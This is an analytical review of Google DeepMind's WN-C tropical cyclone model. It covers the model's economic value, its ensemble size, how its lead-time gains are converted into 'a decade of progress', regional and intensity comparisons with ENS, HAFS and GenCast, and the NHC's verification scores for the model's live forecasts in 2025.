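Without a forecast, the port would know only how often the wind usually arrives, and its cheapest choice would be never to protect itself. Compared with never protecting, the model saves $300,000 and a perfect forecast would save $450,000. The relative economic value is 300,000 / 450,000, or 0.67. A value of 0 means that the forecast is no better than knowing the long-term frequency, and 1 means that it is perfect.

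A forecast's value depends on how much protection costs the user relative to the loss it would prevent. If protection were almost free, the port would always protect and would gain little from a forecast. Alet and colleagues therefore calculate the value for cost-loss ratios from 0.001 to 1.

The researchers also try every possible probability threshold for each ratio and report the best result. A port with a ratio of 0.1 should act whenever the chance of damage exceeds 10%. But if a model's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, the best threshold is 20%, and the study uses that instead. Relative economic value therefore tests whether a model gives higher probabilities before real events than at other times, and wrong percentages don't lower it much. A port that trusted the percentages would get less value from a poorly calibrated model than the study reports. Since WN-C's probabilities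 were more reliable than those of ENS, the method probably understates WN-C's practical advantage.

The researchers scored the probabilities of 34, 50 and 64 kt winds, and of the storm's track, at 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. Alet and colleagues report that WN-C's cumulative probabilities had significantly more value than ENS's for both wind and track, and than GenCast's for track. They describe the gain over ENS as substantial "on many lead times". In the supplement, they plot the gains as curves and test their significance separately for each cost-loss ratio, so no single percentage describes them. WN-C may not be significantly better for every combination of wind threshold, lead time and cost-loss ratio.

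Earlier results fit this pattern. *GenCast* (2023) reported that GenCast's track probabilities had significantly more value than those of ENS for a broad range of cost-loss ratios one day ahead, and for smaller ratios up to seven days ahead. The researchers scored GenCast against storms found in ERA5, the archive it was trained on, and ENS against storms found in ECMWF's operational analyses. When they scored both against the operational analyses, GenCast's lead was smaller, especially one day ahead.

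In the preprint, the track probabilities from the weather-only version of WN-C had more value than GenCast's at lead times of up to five days, for almost all the cost-loss ratios at which either model was useful. The gain was largest for small ratios and longer lead times. A reduced version had the same size and 12-hour steps as GenCast, used one trained copy and learned only from single forecast steps. It still performed as well as GenCast or better, so the larger network can't fully explain the improvement.

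### What 1,000 members add

Google's live system produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. Google DeepMind says the larger ensemble captures rare but consequential outcomes. The company gives the rapid intensification of Hurricane Melissa in 2025 as an example, although the live system still produced only 50 forecasts at a time that year.

Going from 50 to 1,000 members should barely change the best guess, which is the ensemble mean. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the mean's typical error falls by about 1%. The benefit of the extra members is better estimates of small probabilities.

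The lowest probability above zero that an ensemble can give is 2% with 50 members and 0.1% with 1,000. A small ensemble can also miss a rare outcome. The table gives the chance that no member shows a given outcome, assuming the members are independent and the model assigns the outcome its true probability.

| True probability of the outcome | Chance that none of 50 members shows it | Chance that none of 1,000 members shows it |
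|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 2% | 36% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |

If a city has a 1% chance of a direct hit from a major hurricane, a 50-member ensemble will more often than not contain no hit, and a city official would see a probability of zero. If one member shows a hit, the official would see 2%, twice the true risk. Repeated forecasts can therefore jump between zero and 2% or more even if the true risk hasn't changed.

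Such small probabilities matter when protection is very cheap compared with the possible loss. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.001, a $100 precaution prevents a loss of $100,000, so it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1%. A 50-member ensemble can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from no risk or from a risk of 1%.

The authors found that, for users with that ratio, a seven-day forecast from 1,000 members was worth more than a five-day forecast from 50, despite the accuracy lost over the two extra days. Someone who acts only when the risk reaches 30% has much less to gain from the larger ensemble, because 50 members can already estimate such a probability to within about six percentage points, typically.

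The comparison with ENS uses 50 members for both models, so it shows which one forecasts better at equal ensemble size, while the 1,000-member results show what is possible with a model that takes less compute to run. Running 1,000 members still takes 256 TPUs, and Referee 3 asked the authors to name the hardware so that readers wouldn't assume that anyone could do it.

More members reduce sampling error, but they can't correct mistakes in the model. All 1,000 members come from the same four trained copies of the model and start from the same analyses. If all four copies wrongly assign an outcome zero probability, increasing the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 won't produce a forecast of it.

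### No separate test of storm formation

The study doesn't separately test how well WN-C predicts the formation of new storms. The first draft stated that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis". Referee 3 considered this risky, because meteorologists don't agree on exactly when a disturbance becomes a cyclone. The referee asked the authors to define the term and to test at least the time and place of formation, preferably for each ocean basin.

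The authors removed the sentence but declined to add the test, because the wind and track probabilities cover formation indirectly and records of formation are unreliable. NHC forecasters outside the author team had asked that future versions not rely on the centre's live judgement of whether a cyclone exists, so that the model's output would be independent of it.

Unreliable records are a good reason not to score formation to the nearest six hours, but the researchers could still have tested the forecasts with a margin of a day or two and a few hundred kilometres.

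The indirect evidence is strongest at long lead times. Few cyclones last more than seven days, so most of those present on the tenth day of a forecast had probably not formed when it began. A model can't give useful instantaneous probabilities for that day without some ability to predict new storms. But the combined measure doesn't show whether a poor score comes from missing a storm's formation or from getting the track wrong for a storm whose formation the model predicted, so the authors' expectation that WN-C would do much better than ENS remains untested. They also acknowledge that ENS's tendency to form storms too readily has advantages.

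## What an extra day and a decade of progress mean

Google DeepMind sums up WN-C's accuracy as an extra day of forecasting and a decade of progress. Both phrases express errors in kilometres and knots as time, and the results depend on the conversion method.

### Converting errors into hours

The lead-time advantage is how many hours further ahead one model can forecast before its error equals another model's. To calculate it, take the rival's average error at some lead time T. Then find the later lead time T′ at which WN-C's average error has grown to the same size, and subtract:

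lead-time advantage = T′ − T, where WN-C's error at T′ = the rival's error at T

The matching point usually falls between two of WN-C's six-hour steps, so Alet and colleagues interpolate to find it.

In an invented example, an old model's average track error grows by 60 km a day and a new model's by 40 km a day, both starting from zero.

| Old model's lead time | Error of both models | New model's lead time | Lead-time advantage |
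|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 120 km | 3 days | 1 day |
| 4 days | 240 km | 6 days | 2 days |

The new model's error is a third smaller than the old model's at every lead time. The new model can forecast one day further ahead than the old one before its error reaches 120 km, and two days further ahead before it reaches 240 km, so an advantage given in hours means little without the error level.

The lead-time advantage also depends on how quickly the new model's error grows. If the error grows at a steady rate, the advantage equals the reduction in error at a given lead time divided by that rate. At two days, the new model's error is 40 km smaller than the old model's and grows by 40 km a day. Its three-day forecast is therefore as accurate as the old model's two-day forecast, an advantage of one day. If its error grew by only 10 km a day from then on, the advantage would be four days.

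### Gains in track and intensity

The table lists the lead-time gains that Alet and colleagues report for WN-C, and for the two physics-based models over roughly a decade. The last column is the reduction in error divided by the gain in lead time, which shows how fast the better forecast's error was growing.

| Comparison | Error level | Gain in lead time | Reduction in error | Growth of the better forecast's error |
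|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track: WN-C against ENS, 2023–2024 | 300 km | 27 hours | 100 km | 89 km a day |
| Track: ENS in 2015–2024 against ENS in 2005–2014 | 300 km | 22 hours | 65 km | 71 km a day |
| Intensity: WN-C against HWRF, 2023–2024 | 15 kt | 40 hours | 4 kt | 2.4 kt a day |
| Intensity: HWRF in 2019–2024 against HWRF in 2009–2014 | 15 kt | 31 hours | Not stated | – |

The 27 hours and the 100 km measure the same gap between the two track-error curves, one in time and the other in distance. When the average error of ENS reaches 300 km, that of WN-C is still 200 km, and it reaches 300 km only 27 hours further into the forecast.

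WN-C's average track error at three days is only around 100 km, so an error of 300 km is typical only later in the forecast. The 27-hour figure therefore doesn't directly support Google DeepMind's comparison of three-day forecasts with earlier two-day ones, which involves smaller errors.

WN-C's error reduction is proportionally smaller for intensity (27%) than for track (33%), but its gain in hours is larger (40 compared with 27) because intensity errors grow slowly. The intensity gain is also more sensitive to small changes in error. At a growth rate of 2.4 kt a day, an extra 1 kt of error in WN-C's intensity forecasts would cut the gain by about ten hours, while an extra 10 km of track error would cut the track gain by less than three.

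Both figures come from late forecasts, which don't account for the wait for results. Because ENS results arrive later, WeatherNext's practical gain in track forecasting would be up to about six hours larger.

Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) reported a larger gain over ENS when the company launched the live forecasts. In the North Atlantic and East Pacific in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than ENS's. They were about as accurate as ENS's 3.5-day forecasts, an advantage of 36 hours.

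The 36-hour and 27-hour figures can both be right. The 36-hour figure comes from an early company evaluation and covers two ocean basins, starting from a fixed lead time of five days. The 27-hour figure covers the whole globe and starts from an error of 300 km. "About a day" is a fair summary of the two, but a more exact number depends on the basin and the error level.

### The gain for general weather

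For general weather, Alet and colleagues found an average gain of 26.2 hours over ENS and 18.8 hours over GenCast in 2023. They calculated the gain separately for each weather variable, height and lead time, using the CRPS, which scores the whole ensemble, instead of the error of the ensemble mean. They stopped at ten days so they wouldn't have to guess how WN-C's error grows after its forecasts end.

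The gains behind these averages vary widely. For some variables high in the atmosphere, the gain over ENS reached 72 hours, the top of the chart's scale, and such values raise the average.

The general-weather gain also shows how much the shape of an error curve matters. WN-C's CRPS was on average only 10.8% lower than that of ENS, whereas its track error was a third lower at the 300 km level. Yet both improvements come to just over a day. Scores for general weather level off at long lead times, as forecasts lose their skill and become little better than a guess from the long-term climate. On such a flat curve, a small improvement is worth many hours. (The two averages don't match exactly, because the 10.8% covers lead times up to 15 days and the 26.2 hours only those up to ten.)

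The similarity between the gains for general weather and for storm tracks is therefore partly a coincidence. A gain of about a day in both is physically plausible, because large-scale winds steer the storms. But the 26.2 hours also averages in variables such as humidity and surface temperature, which are of little use for predicting where a storm will go.

### Where the decade comes from

To put WN-C's gains in context, Alet and colleagues measured how fast physics-based forecasts had improved. For track, they compared ENS's ensemble-mean forecasts in all basins between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. Pooling years evens out seasons in which storms were unusually easy or hard to forecast. For intensity, they compared HWRF's forecasts for the North Atlantic and East Pacific between two six-year periods, also centred a decade apart.

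Dividing WN-C's gains by these rates gives its progress in years. Its 27-hour gain over ENS equals about 12 years of progress at 22 hours a decade. Its 100 km reduction in track error equals about 15 years at 65 km a decade, and its 40-hour gain for intensity equals about 13 years at 31 hours a decade. Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) rounds this down to "roughly a decade of meteorological progress in one model".

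A decade of progress is a reasonably consistent measure for track forecasts. Alet and colleagues cite earlier research that found physics-based forecasts of large-scale weather patterns gained about one day of useful lead time per decade. Official track forecasts from the NHC and from agencies in the western North Pacific improved at a similar pace. The 22 hours for ENS is consistent with that rate.

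Intensity forecasts have not improved as steadily. The NHC's intensity errors in the Atlantic barely fell between 1970 and 2010, and began to fall substantially only after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, a US government programme, put large sums into HWRF. The 31 hours therefore comes from a period of unusually fast progress. This makes the comparison stricter for WN-C, since almost any clear improvement would amount to many decades of progress at the 1970–2010 rate.

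"A decade" measures the size of the gain by the pace of past progress. Physics-based models may take more or less time than that to catch up, because they may improve faster or slower than they have in the past.

### How well the comparison holds up

The intensity claim is weaker because it compares WN-C with HWRF, which HAFS had replaced for most of the test period. HWRF's long record makes it suitable for measuring a historical rate of progress, but the 40-hour lead is over an older model, and HAFS may already have provided some of that improvement.

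The supplement does not include a figure for WN-C's lead-time advantage over HAFS. Google DeepMind says WN-C's average advantage over "other top weather models" is more than 24 hours for track, intensity and wind structure, but it doesn't give a separate figure for each model. It is therefore safer to claim an advantage of about a day for intensity than one of 40 hours.

Averaging also affects the intensity comparison. The historical gain of 31 hours comes from comparing single HWRF forecasts with each other, whereas the 40 hours comes from comparing the mean of 50 WN-C forecasts with a single HWRF forecast. In the idealised case, averaging reduces error by 29%, about as much as WN-C's whole 27% advantage over HWRF. The real reduction is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the 40 hours. The track comparison avoids this problem because it uses ensemble means throughout.

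In the 2023–2024 tests, WN-C and the model it was compared with forecast the same storms at the same times, but the historical comparison uses different storms for ENS in 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. If the later storms were easier to forecast, ENS itself improved by less than 22 hours, and WN-C's gain equals more than 12 years of progress. If they were harder, the reverse is true. Ten years of storms from every ocean should limit this effect for track. The risk is greater for HWRF, which has only six years and two basins in each period. WN-C's own gains were also measured over only two seasons, so the conversion to 12 or 13 years is much less exact than it looks.

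### Building on physics-based progress

WN-C builds on the decade of work to which Google compares it, rather than replacing it. ENS improved because of faster computers, better observations of the atmosphere and better data assimilation. WN-C learned from the ECMWF's analyses and starts every forecast from them, so it benefits from the same advances. It would almost certainly forecast less well with analyses of 2010 quality, though nobody has tested how much less.

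In the preprint on the weather-only model, Alet and colleagues took data assimilation "as a given", as is standard in operational forecasting. Referee 1 wrote in the *Peer Review File* that WN-C should be presented as an efficient forecast model that starts from analyses, "rather than a final solution". Alet and colleagues agreed that WN-C still depends on the output of physics-based systems, and said so in the paper.

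This dependence makes the track result more impressive in one respect. WN-C and ENS both start from the ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere, so WN-C's 27-hour advantage has to come from the forecasting step, including what WN-C learned in training, rather than from better observations. ENS gained 22 hours over a decade through improvements in observations, data assimilation and the forecast model together, while WN-C added a larger gain by changing only the forecast model.

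The distinction matters for research funding. Referee 3 feared that the paper would give the impression of a "solved problem" at a time when some public weather services were losing funding, and asked the authors to discuss what remained to be done. They expanded the conclusion and softened their language. In the second round, the referee pointed out that much research in tropical meteorology uses little or no AI, and that the reply had not addressed the threat to that research. The authors answered that they could not justify categorical statements about the future of non-AI research, but said they had described limitations that leave room for it. Cutting spending on satellites or data assimilation because of "a decade of progress in one model" would reduce the supply of data the model runs on.

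### Accuracy and warning time

Coverage of the model often presents an extra day of accuracy as an extra day of warning. In *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning*, which announced a science prize for WN-C from the website Gizmodo, Lapointe (2026) wrote that the model gives forecasters that extra day. Hunt introduced the interview with Ferran Alet by saying that AI helps "warn communities earlier than ever". Google DeepMind says more cautiously that the forecasts "can give" an extra day of warning, and refers readers to their national weather service for official warnings.

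The study measures errors in forecasts and doesn't measure when anyone received a warning. Several decisions lie between the two.

First, forecasters combine guidance from several models with their own judgement. An average of good models is often more accurate than any one of them, so the official forecast may already have been more accurate than ENS alone. If so, adding WN-C would improve it by less than 27 hours.

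Agencies also have rules about when to warn. The NHC normally issues a hurricane warning about 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds on the coast. If its forecasts become more accurate and the rule stays the same, the warning will still come at about 36 hours. But the NHC will be able to choose better which places to warn, so fewer people will prepare for a storm that misses them.

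Some storms form too close to land for forecasters to gain an extra day. If a cyclone forms 36 hours from land, they can issue a three-day warning only by predicting its formation, which the study doesn't test separately. The gain is also an average over many forecasts, so a community can't count on it for a particular storm.

Google DeepMind cites Hurricane Melissa in 2025 as an example of a better warning. It says WN-C helped the NHC predict the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica, which let the centre warn people in advance. It doesn't say how much later the warning would have come without the model, so we can't tell from this example whether WN-C gave people an extra day.

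Suppose a county needs 48 hours to evacuate its coast, and its officials won't give the order until the average track error for the expected landfall is below 150 km. The old model reaches that accuracy two days ahead, which leaves no time to spare, and a new model reaches it three days ahead. The officials could either start the evacuation a day earlier, so that hospitals and people without cars have longer to leave, or still start two days ahead and use the smaller error to evacuate a shorter stretch of coast.

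## Where the advantage was largest and smallest

Google DeepMind's figure of more than 24 hours for WN-C's advantage is an average, so the model could still do no better than its rivals in some places or for some kinds of storm. Its lead over ENS was similar in every ocean. The margin was smallest against HAFS on intensity.

### By place and by rival

Alet and colleagues mapped the difference between WN-C's errors and those of ENS and HAFS for storms in 2023 and 2024. For each position in a storm's record, they averaged the difference in error over every forecast for that moment in which both models included the storm. If a hurricane was south of Cuba at noon on Friday, for example, the forecasts for that time that started on Monday and on Thursday both count towards the same point on the map.

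The authors included disturbances and extratropical storms in the map to cover more of the ocean, but the main scores leave them out. IBTrACS contains an extratropical storm only if it was once a tropical cyclone, so the extratropical storms on the map are former hurricanes and typhoons, not ordinary winter storms. A good forecast for a former hurricane off Newfoundland can improve the results on the map without affecting the main scores.

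WN-C improved on ENS's track and intensity forecasts by a mostly uniform amount across basins and storms. In rare cases it did much worse. The authors don't identify those storms, so forecasters can't tell whether the failures had a common cause. The track comparison with HAFS showed the same pattern, though only in the North Atlantic and East Pacific.

The authors saw no clear sign that WeatherNext's advantage depended on the basin or on distance from land. The result for land is more surprising, because HAFS might have been expected to catch up as storms approached a mountainous coast. Its 2 km nest represents coastal mountains in some detail, while a 28 km grid blurs them. But the supplement gives no average gain for each basin and no statistical test of the effect of land, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

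The maps also don't separate the effect of location from that of lead time. Most forecasts of a storm start after it has entered the record, so the average error at a point from its second day includes only short forecasts, while the average at a point from its eighth day includes forecasts made a week ahead. The gap between two models' track errors usually widens with lead time. Points late in a storm's life, which are often nearer land or further from the equator, will therefore tend to show larger differences even if geography has no effect.

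On intensity, HAFS had a lower error than WeatherNext more often than ENS did. The authors call the comparison with HAFS "more nuanced". It is also more informative than the comparison with ENS, which underestimates storm intensity in every ocean and is therefore easy to beat on wind speed.

WN-C can have a lower average error even if HAFS often beats it. If WN-C's intensity errors were typically 10 kt and HAFS's 12 kt, and both followed independent bell curves centred on zero, HAFS would still be closer to the truth in about 44% of forecasts. That figure is only a rough guide, because each point on the real map averages several forecasts, which removes some of the random variation. Forecasters would still have reason to look at HAFS, because a model that is slightly worse on average can be right in some of the cases where WN-C is wrong.

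In the first draft, the authors suggested that a model's early performance on a storm could guide forecasters later in the storm. The maps seemed to show that when WN-C did better early in a storm, it continued to do better. Referee 5 could not see this pattern. The authors removed the passage and acknowledged in the *Peer Review File* that they had not verified the method.

In *TCBench*, an outside benchmark, a model called FNV3P2 had the lowest average CRPS for track and intensity on North Atlantic storms from 2023, among the models with those scores. Its name suggests it is a version of the live WN-C. The test is fair only if that version was not trained on the 2023 storms. *TCBench* uses the North Atlantic because the NHC's archive made forecasts from its specialised models easy to obtain. Such comparisons are harder to make in other oceans.

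### By storm strength

Referee 5 asked whether WN-C's track forecasts were better for storms of particular strengths. The authors responded with several correlations, but these mainly involve intensity errors, and none shows how the track advantage varies with storm strength.

They used the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

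Here xᵢ is the storm's observed wind speed in case i, yᵢ is the size of the forecast error in that case, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages across cases.

WN-C's intensity errors tended to be larger for stronger storms. The correlation between error and storm strength was about 0.38 to 0.50 at lead times of one, three, five and seven days. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with storm strength accounts for about 14% to 25% of the variation in error. The authors attribute the trend to the difficulty of capturing the extreme peak winds of major hurricanes.

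They then subtracted HAFS's error from WN-C's in each case and compared the difference with the storm's strength. They found no significant correlation at one, three or five days. If WN-C's errors grow with strength but the gap does not change, HAFS's errors must grow at about the same rate.

The same gap in knots is a smaller percentage of a larger error. For example, if WN-C's error is 6 kt and HAFS's is 8 kt for weak storms, WN-C's is 25% lower. If the errors are 16 and 18 kt for strong storms, WN-C's is only 11% lower.

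The authors concluded that WN-C's advantage over HAFS is "uniform across the entire spectrum of storm intensities". A correlation near zero doesn't establish that, because it can miss a change that affects only the strongest storms (the table gives an invented example). It does make a strong, steady trend unlikely, such as a lead that shrinks with every extra 10 kt of wind.

| Observed wind | Number of forecasts | WN-C's error minus HAFS's |
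|---|---|---|
| 40 kt | 100 | −1 kt |
| 80 kt | 80 | −5 kt |
| 140 kt | 20 | +2 kt |

If every forecast in a table row has the difference shown for that row, WN-C's error averages 2.3 kt lower than HAFS's, and the correlation between the difference and storm strength is 0.00. WN-C is worse for the 140 kt storms, but its larger lead at 80 kt offsets this in the calculation.

The sample may also be too small to reveal a weak trend. With 200 independent cases, roughly the number in the five-day comparison with HAFS, a correlation must be larger than about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level. The actual cases include many forecasts of the same storm, so they contain less information than 200 independent ones would. Very few storms reach 140 kt, and one long-lived hurricane can account for most of the forecasts at that intensity.

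WN-C may well beat HAFS on the most violent hurricanes, but the published correlations don't show it. Average errors for each hurricane category, with uncertainty ranges based on resampling whole storms, would test this more directly. The authors didn't provide these, and they left the correlations out of the paper itself to limit its length.

The researchers also suggested that forecasters could prefer WN-C to HAFS with about equal confidence at all intensities. But they sorted the cases by the strength storms actually reached, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. A storm that both models forecast to peak at 90 kt may reach 140 kt, and the researchers would then count it among the strong ones. To guide a choice between models, the comparison should also sort cases by forecast strength.

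### When storms change direction

Referee 5 also observed from the draft's maps that WN-C's track forecasts seemed to improve on ENS and HAFS most when a storm substantially changed direction, for example during recurvature. In the northern hemisphere, a recurving storm moves west along the southern side of a high-pressure system, turns north around the system's edge, then heads north-east in the westerly winds beyond it.

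An advantage at these turns would be valuable because a forecast that has a hurricane turning 12 hours too late may show it striking land when it will stay at sea. The timing of the turn depends on pressure systems far from the storm, so WN-C's better forecasts of global weather could plausibly help.

But a uniform percentage gain would produce the same pattern on a map of differences in kilometres. If WN-C's track error were always a third smaller than ENS's, the gain would be 30 km on a straight path where ENS is wrong by 90 km, and 100 km at a difficult turn where ENS is wrong by 300 km. Recurvature also tends to come late in a storm's life, when the points on the map include more long-range forecasts.

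The authors did not test the referee's observation. Their reply deals only with storm strength, and the published supplement doesn't discuss changes of direction. A test would need a fixed definition of a turn, such as a change in heading of at least 45 degrees within a day, and a comparison of percentage gains at the same lead times for turning and straight-moving storms.

### By lead time

WN-C's advantage in kilometres and knots has to be small at the very start of a forecast, because the correction that turns late forecasts into early ones moves each model's storm to the same observed position and wind speed. WN-C's track advantage then grows as the forecasts diverge, reaching 140 km over ENS by day five in the company's 2025 evaluation.

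Percentage gains can instead shrink as lead time increases, as they did in the study's comparison of WN-C with GenCast on general weather. At short lead times, WN-C's CRPS was about 10% better for surface wind speed and about 15% better for the height difference between the 300 and 500 hPa pressure surfaces. That difference reflects the temperature of the air between them, which matters for cyclones because they have warm cores. All forecasts lose skill as small errors spread, which leaves less room for one model to outperform another in percentage terms.

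In the supplement, the authors test statistical significance at each lead time for ten measures against ENS, five against HAFS and four against GenCast. They mark the significant lead times on charts but don't list them in the text. They state more generally that WN-C was significantly more accurate than HAFS on intensity and wind radii, but this doesn't mean that the difference was significant at every lead time. A non-significant difference at one lead time also wouldn't show that the models were equally good, because the sample might have been too small to detect a difference.

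Small samples limit what can be concluded from the study at lead times beyond five days in the comparison with HAFS and seven days in the other paired tests. Forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so the number of separate storms matters most. A storm that lasts ten days supplies only 13 cases at a lead time of seven days. If every storm in the comparison with GenCast had lasted that long, the 211 seven-day cases would have come from about 16 storms.

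Errors also vary more at long lead times. Suppose the difference between two models' track errors has a standard deviation across storms of 40 km at one day and 250 km at seven. With 100 storms at one day, the standard error of the average difference is 40 / √100 = 4 km. With 16 storms at seven days, it is 250 / √16, or about 63 km. A true advantage of 50 km would be obvious in the one-day sample but too small to confirm in the seven-day sample.

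The unpaired tests extend the evidence to ten days, but they don't give an average error in kilometres or knots.

### Weaker records outside the US-monitored basins

WN-C uses the same trained parameters in every ocean, so training data from one basin can affect its forecasts in all of them. This helps where records are sparse, because cyclones follow the same physical laws everywhere. But it is also why Referee 3 worried that the model could carry over errors from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean.

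For example, a storm's wind depends on how far its central pressure falls below the surrounding pressure. If the surrounding pressure is lower in one ocean than in another, two storms with the same central pressure will have different winds. A model trained mainly on storms from the ocean with higher surrounding pressure might then forecast winds that are too strong in the other ocean. WN-C receives the surrounding pressure and the location as inputs, so it can learn such differences, but only if the storm records are accurate enough to show them.

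The authors accepted that this could happen in principle, but relied mainly on WN-C's consistent improvements across basins as evidence that it generalises well. That evidence is weaker for intensity, because outside the two US-monitored basins the physics-based comparison is with ENS, whose winds are too low. If ENS forecasts were 20 kt too weak for Indian Ocean cyclones, and WN-C's were 8 kt too strong because of a pattern carried over from the Atlantic, WN-C's error would still be 12 kt smaller and the map would show an improvement. HAFS would be a harder test, but the study has no HAFS forecasts for those basins.

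In the 2025 scores from Allen and colleagues, the live model's average intensity error was slightly lower across all basins than in the two that the US monitors, so the model was apparently no less accurate elsewhere. This is some evidence against a large carried-over error, which should have raised the all-basin average unless the storm records contained the same error.

Several weather agencies had also asked the authors about their reliance on US estimates, and the authors added a clarification to the paper's methods. They could have checked further using other agencies' wind speeds, which they had converted to the US scale for training but not used in scoring. The conversion removes consistent differences between agencies but not their disagreements about individual storms, so scoring Indian Ocean forecasts against both the US and the other agencies' estimates would show how much the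 intensity results depend on the choice of agency.

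## Results in live use during the 2025 and 2026 seasons

Google began publishing WN-C's live forecasts on its Weather Lab website on 12 June 2025, and forecasters at the NHC and the UK Met Office used them that season. Live forecasting is a harder test than scoring past storms because developers can't tune a model to storms that haven't formed yet, and a late forecast is of little use. The tracker also has to start from agencies' same-day estimate of a storm's position, whereas in the tests on past seasons it started from positions they had reviewed afterwards. One referee for Alet and colleagues, who had scored the live model in separate research, called live forecasts "significantly harder than standard ML [machine learning] evaluation".

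### The tracker upgrade

For the first three and a half months, forecasters saw a weaker version of the system than the one in the paper, with the same neural network but two faults in the tracker that reads its storm maps. The tracker could jump to a wrong position, and it estimated wind speeds and radii by averaging over the area around the centre. WN-C predicts how far the winds would reach from one exact centre, so averaging combined radii that belonged to different centres.

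Google released a corrected tracker on 25 September 2025. Alet and colleagues compared three sets of forecasts for the 2025 storms in the North Atlantic and East Pacific: one made with the old tracker, one made with the new tracker, and the live forecasts, which switched trackers in September. They left out other oceans because the records there were still provisional. The new tracker noticeably improved the intensity forecasts and greatly improved the wind radius forecasts. All three sets came from the same network, so the gain came entirely from extracting storm data from its maps more accurately.

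The study's results for 2023 and 2024, which use the new tracker, therefore overstate the accuracy of the forecasts available in the summer of 2025, especially for storm size. The old tracker could still produce good forecasts of track and intensity. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reported that the model gave the best track and intensity forecasts for the August hurricane up to three days ahead. The scores came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and one of the Nature paper's authors.

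### The National Hurricane Center's scores for 2025

The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored the live forecasts against the reviewed best tracks. In the report, GDMI is WN-C's ensemble mean, adjusted to the storm's latest observed position and wind speed. Two of the report's four authors also co-wrote the Nature paper, so it isn't fully independent, but it applies the same rules to every model and to the NHC's own forecasts.

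The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five East Pacific storms of the season, because GDMI wasn't available yet. The table gives average track errors, converted from nautical miles to kilometres. GFS is the US weather service's main global model.

| Forecast (NHC label) | Atlantic, day 1 | Atlantic, day 3 | Atlantic, day 5 | East Pacific, day 1 | East Pacific, day 3 | East Pacific, day 5 |
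|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-C (GDMI) | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast (OFCL) | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| HRES (EMXI) | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
| HAFS-A (HFAI) | 84 | 198 | 334 | 61 | 158 | 302 |
| GFS (GFSI) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

WN-C had a lower track error than every other individual model in the comparison, in both basins and at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. Its three-day error averaged about 105 km across the two basins, close to the roughly 100 km that Google DeepMind gives for 2023 to 2025.

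The scores also support the claim of an extra day of lead time, at least up to four days ahead. In the Atlantic, WN-C's three-day error (123 km) was close to HRES's two-day error (121 km). In the East Pacific, WN-C's four-day error (105 km) was only slightly larger than HRES's two-day error (100 km). Some of this advantage may come from faster delivery, because the NHC's method allows a run up to 12 hours old when a newer one hasn't arrived.

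WN-C's lead over HRES shrank to about 1% for five-day forecasts in the Atlantic. That average rests on only 59 forecasts, which could have come from three ten-day hurricanes, so it may reflect the particular storms more than the model's general accuracy.

WN-C's track forecasts were also more accurate than the NHC's official ones at most lead times. Their error was 18% lower at three days in the Atlantic and 27% lower at four days in the East Pacific. NHC forecasters could consult WN-C before issuing their own forecasts, so at those lead times they would have done better on average by using its track unchanged. They could not have known this in advance, because 2025 was the first season in which the NHC used AI models in real time.

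The results for intensity, in knots, are less one-sided.

| Forecast (NHC label) | Atlantic, day 1 | Atlantic, day 3 | Atlantic, day 5 | East Pacific, day 1 | East Pacific, day 3 | East Pacific, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-C (GDMI) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast (OFCL) | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HAFS-A (HFAI) | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
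| HAFS-B (HFBI) | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| HRES (EMXI) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Number of forecasts | 174 | 104 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, WN-C was the best individual model for intensity up to 4 days ahead and about as accurate as the official forecast at most lead times. In the East Pacific, it was the best individual model only up to 2 days ahead. HAFS-B was more accurate at 2.5 and 3 days, and HAFS-A was more accurate at 4 and 5 days. HAFS-A's 5-day error was 4.7 kt lower than WN-C's.

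In the study's tests on 2023 and 2024, by contrast, WN-C forecast intensity better than the regional models at almost all lead times. The old tracker probably accounts for some of the difference, and chance could have had a large effect in a sample of only 49 forecasts. Still, in 2025 East Pacific forecasters had good reason to keep consulting HAFS for forecasts more than two days ahead.

Errors from different basins or years are hard to compare because some storms are harder to forecast than others. Cangialosi and colleagues allow for this by calculating skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

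skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for intensity is a statistical forecast based on how past storms behaved, without information about the current atmosphere. Its three-day error was 31.0 kt in the Atlantic and 19.3 kt in the East Pacific. Because the baseline's error was larger in the Atlantic, WN-C's three-day skill was higher there (53%, compared with 33% in the East Pacific), even though its own error in knots was also larger. The official forecast's skill was 53% in the Atlantic and 46% in the East Pacific.

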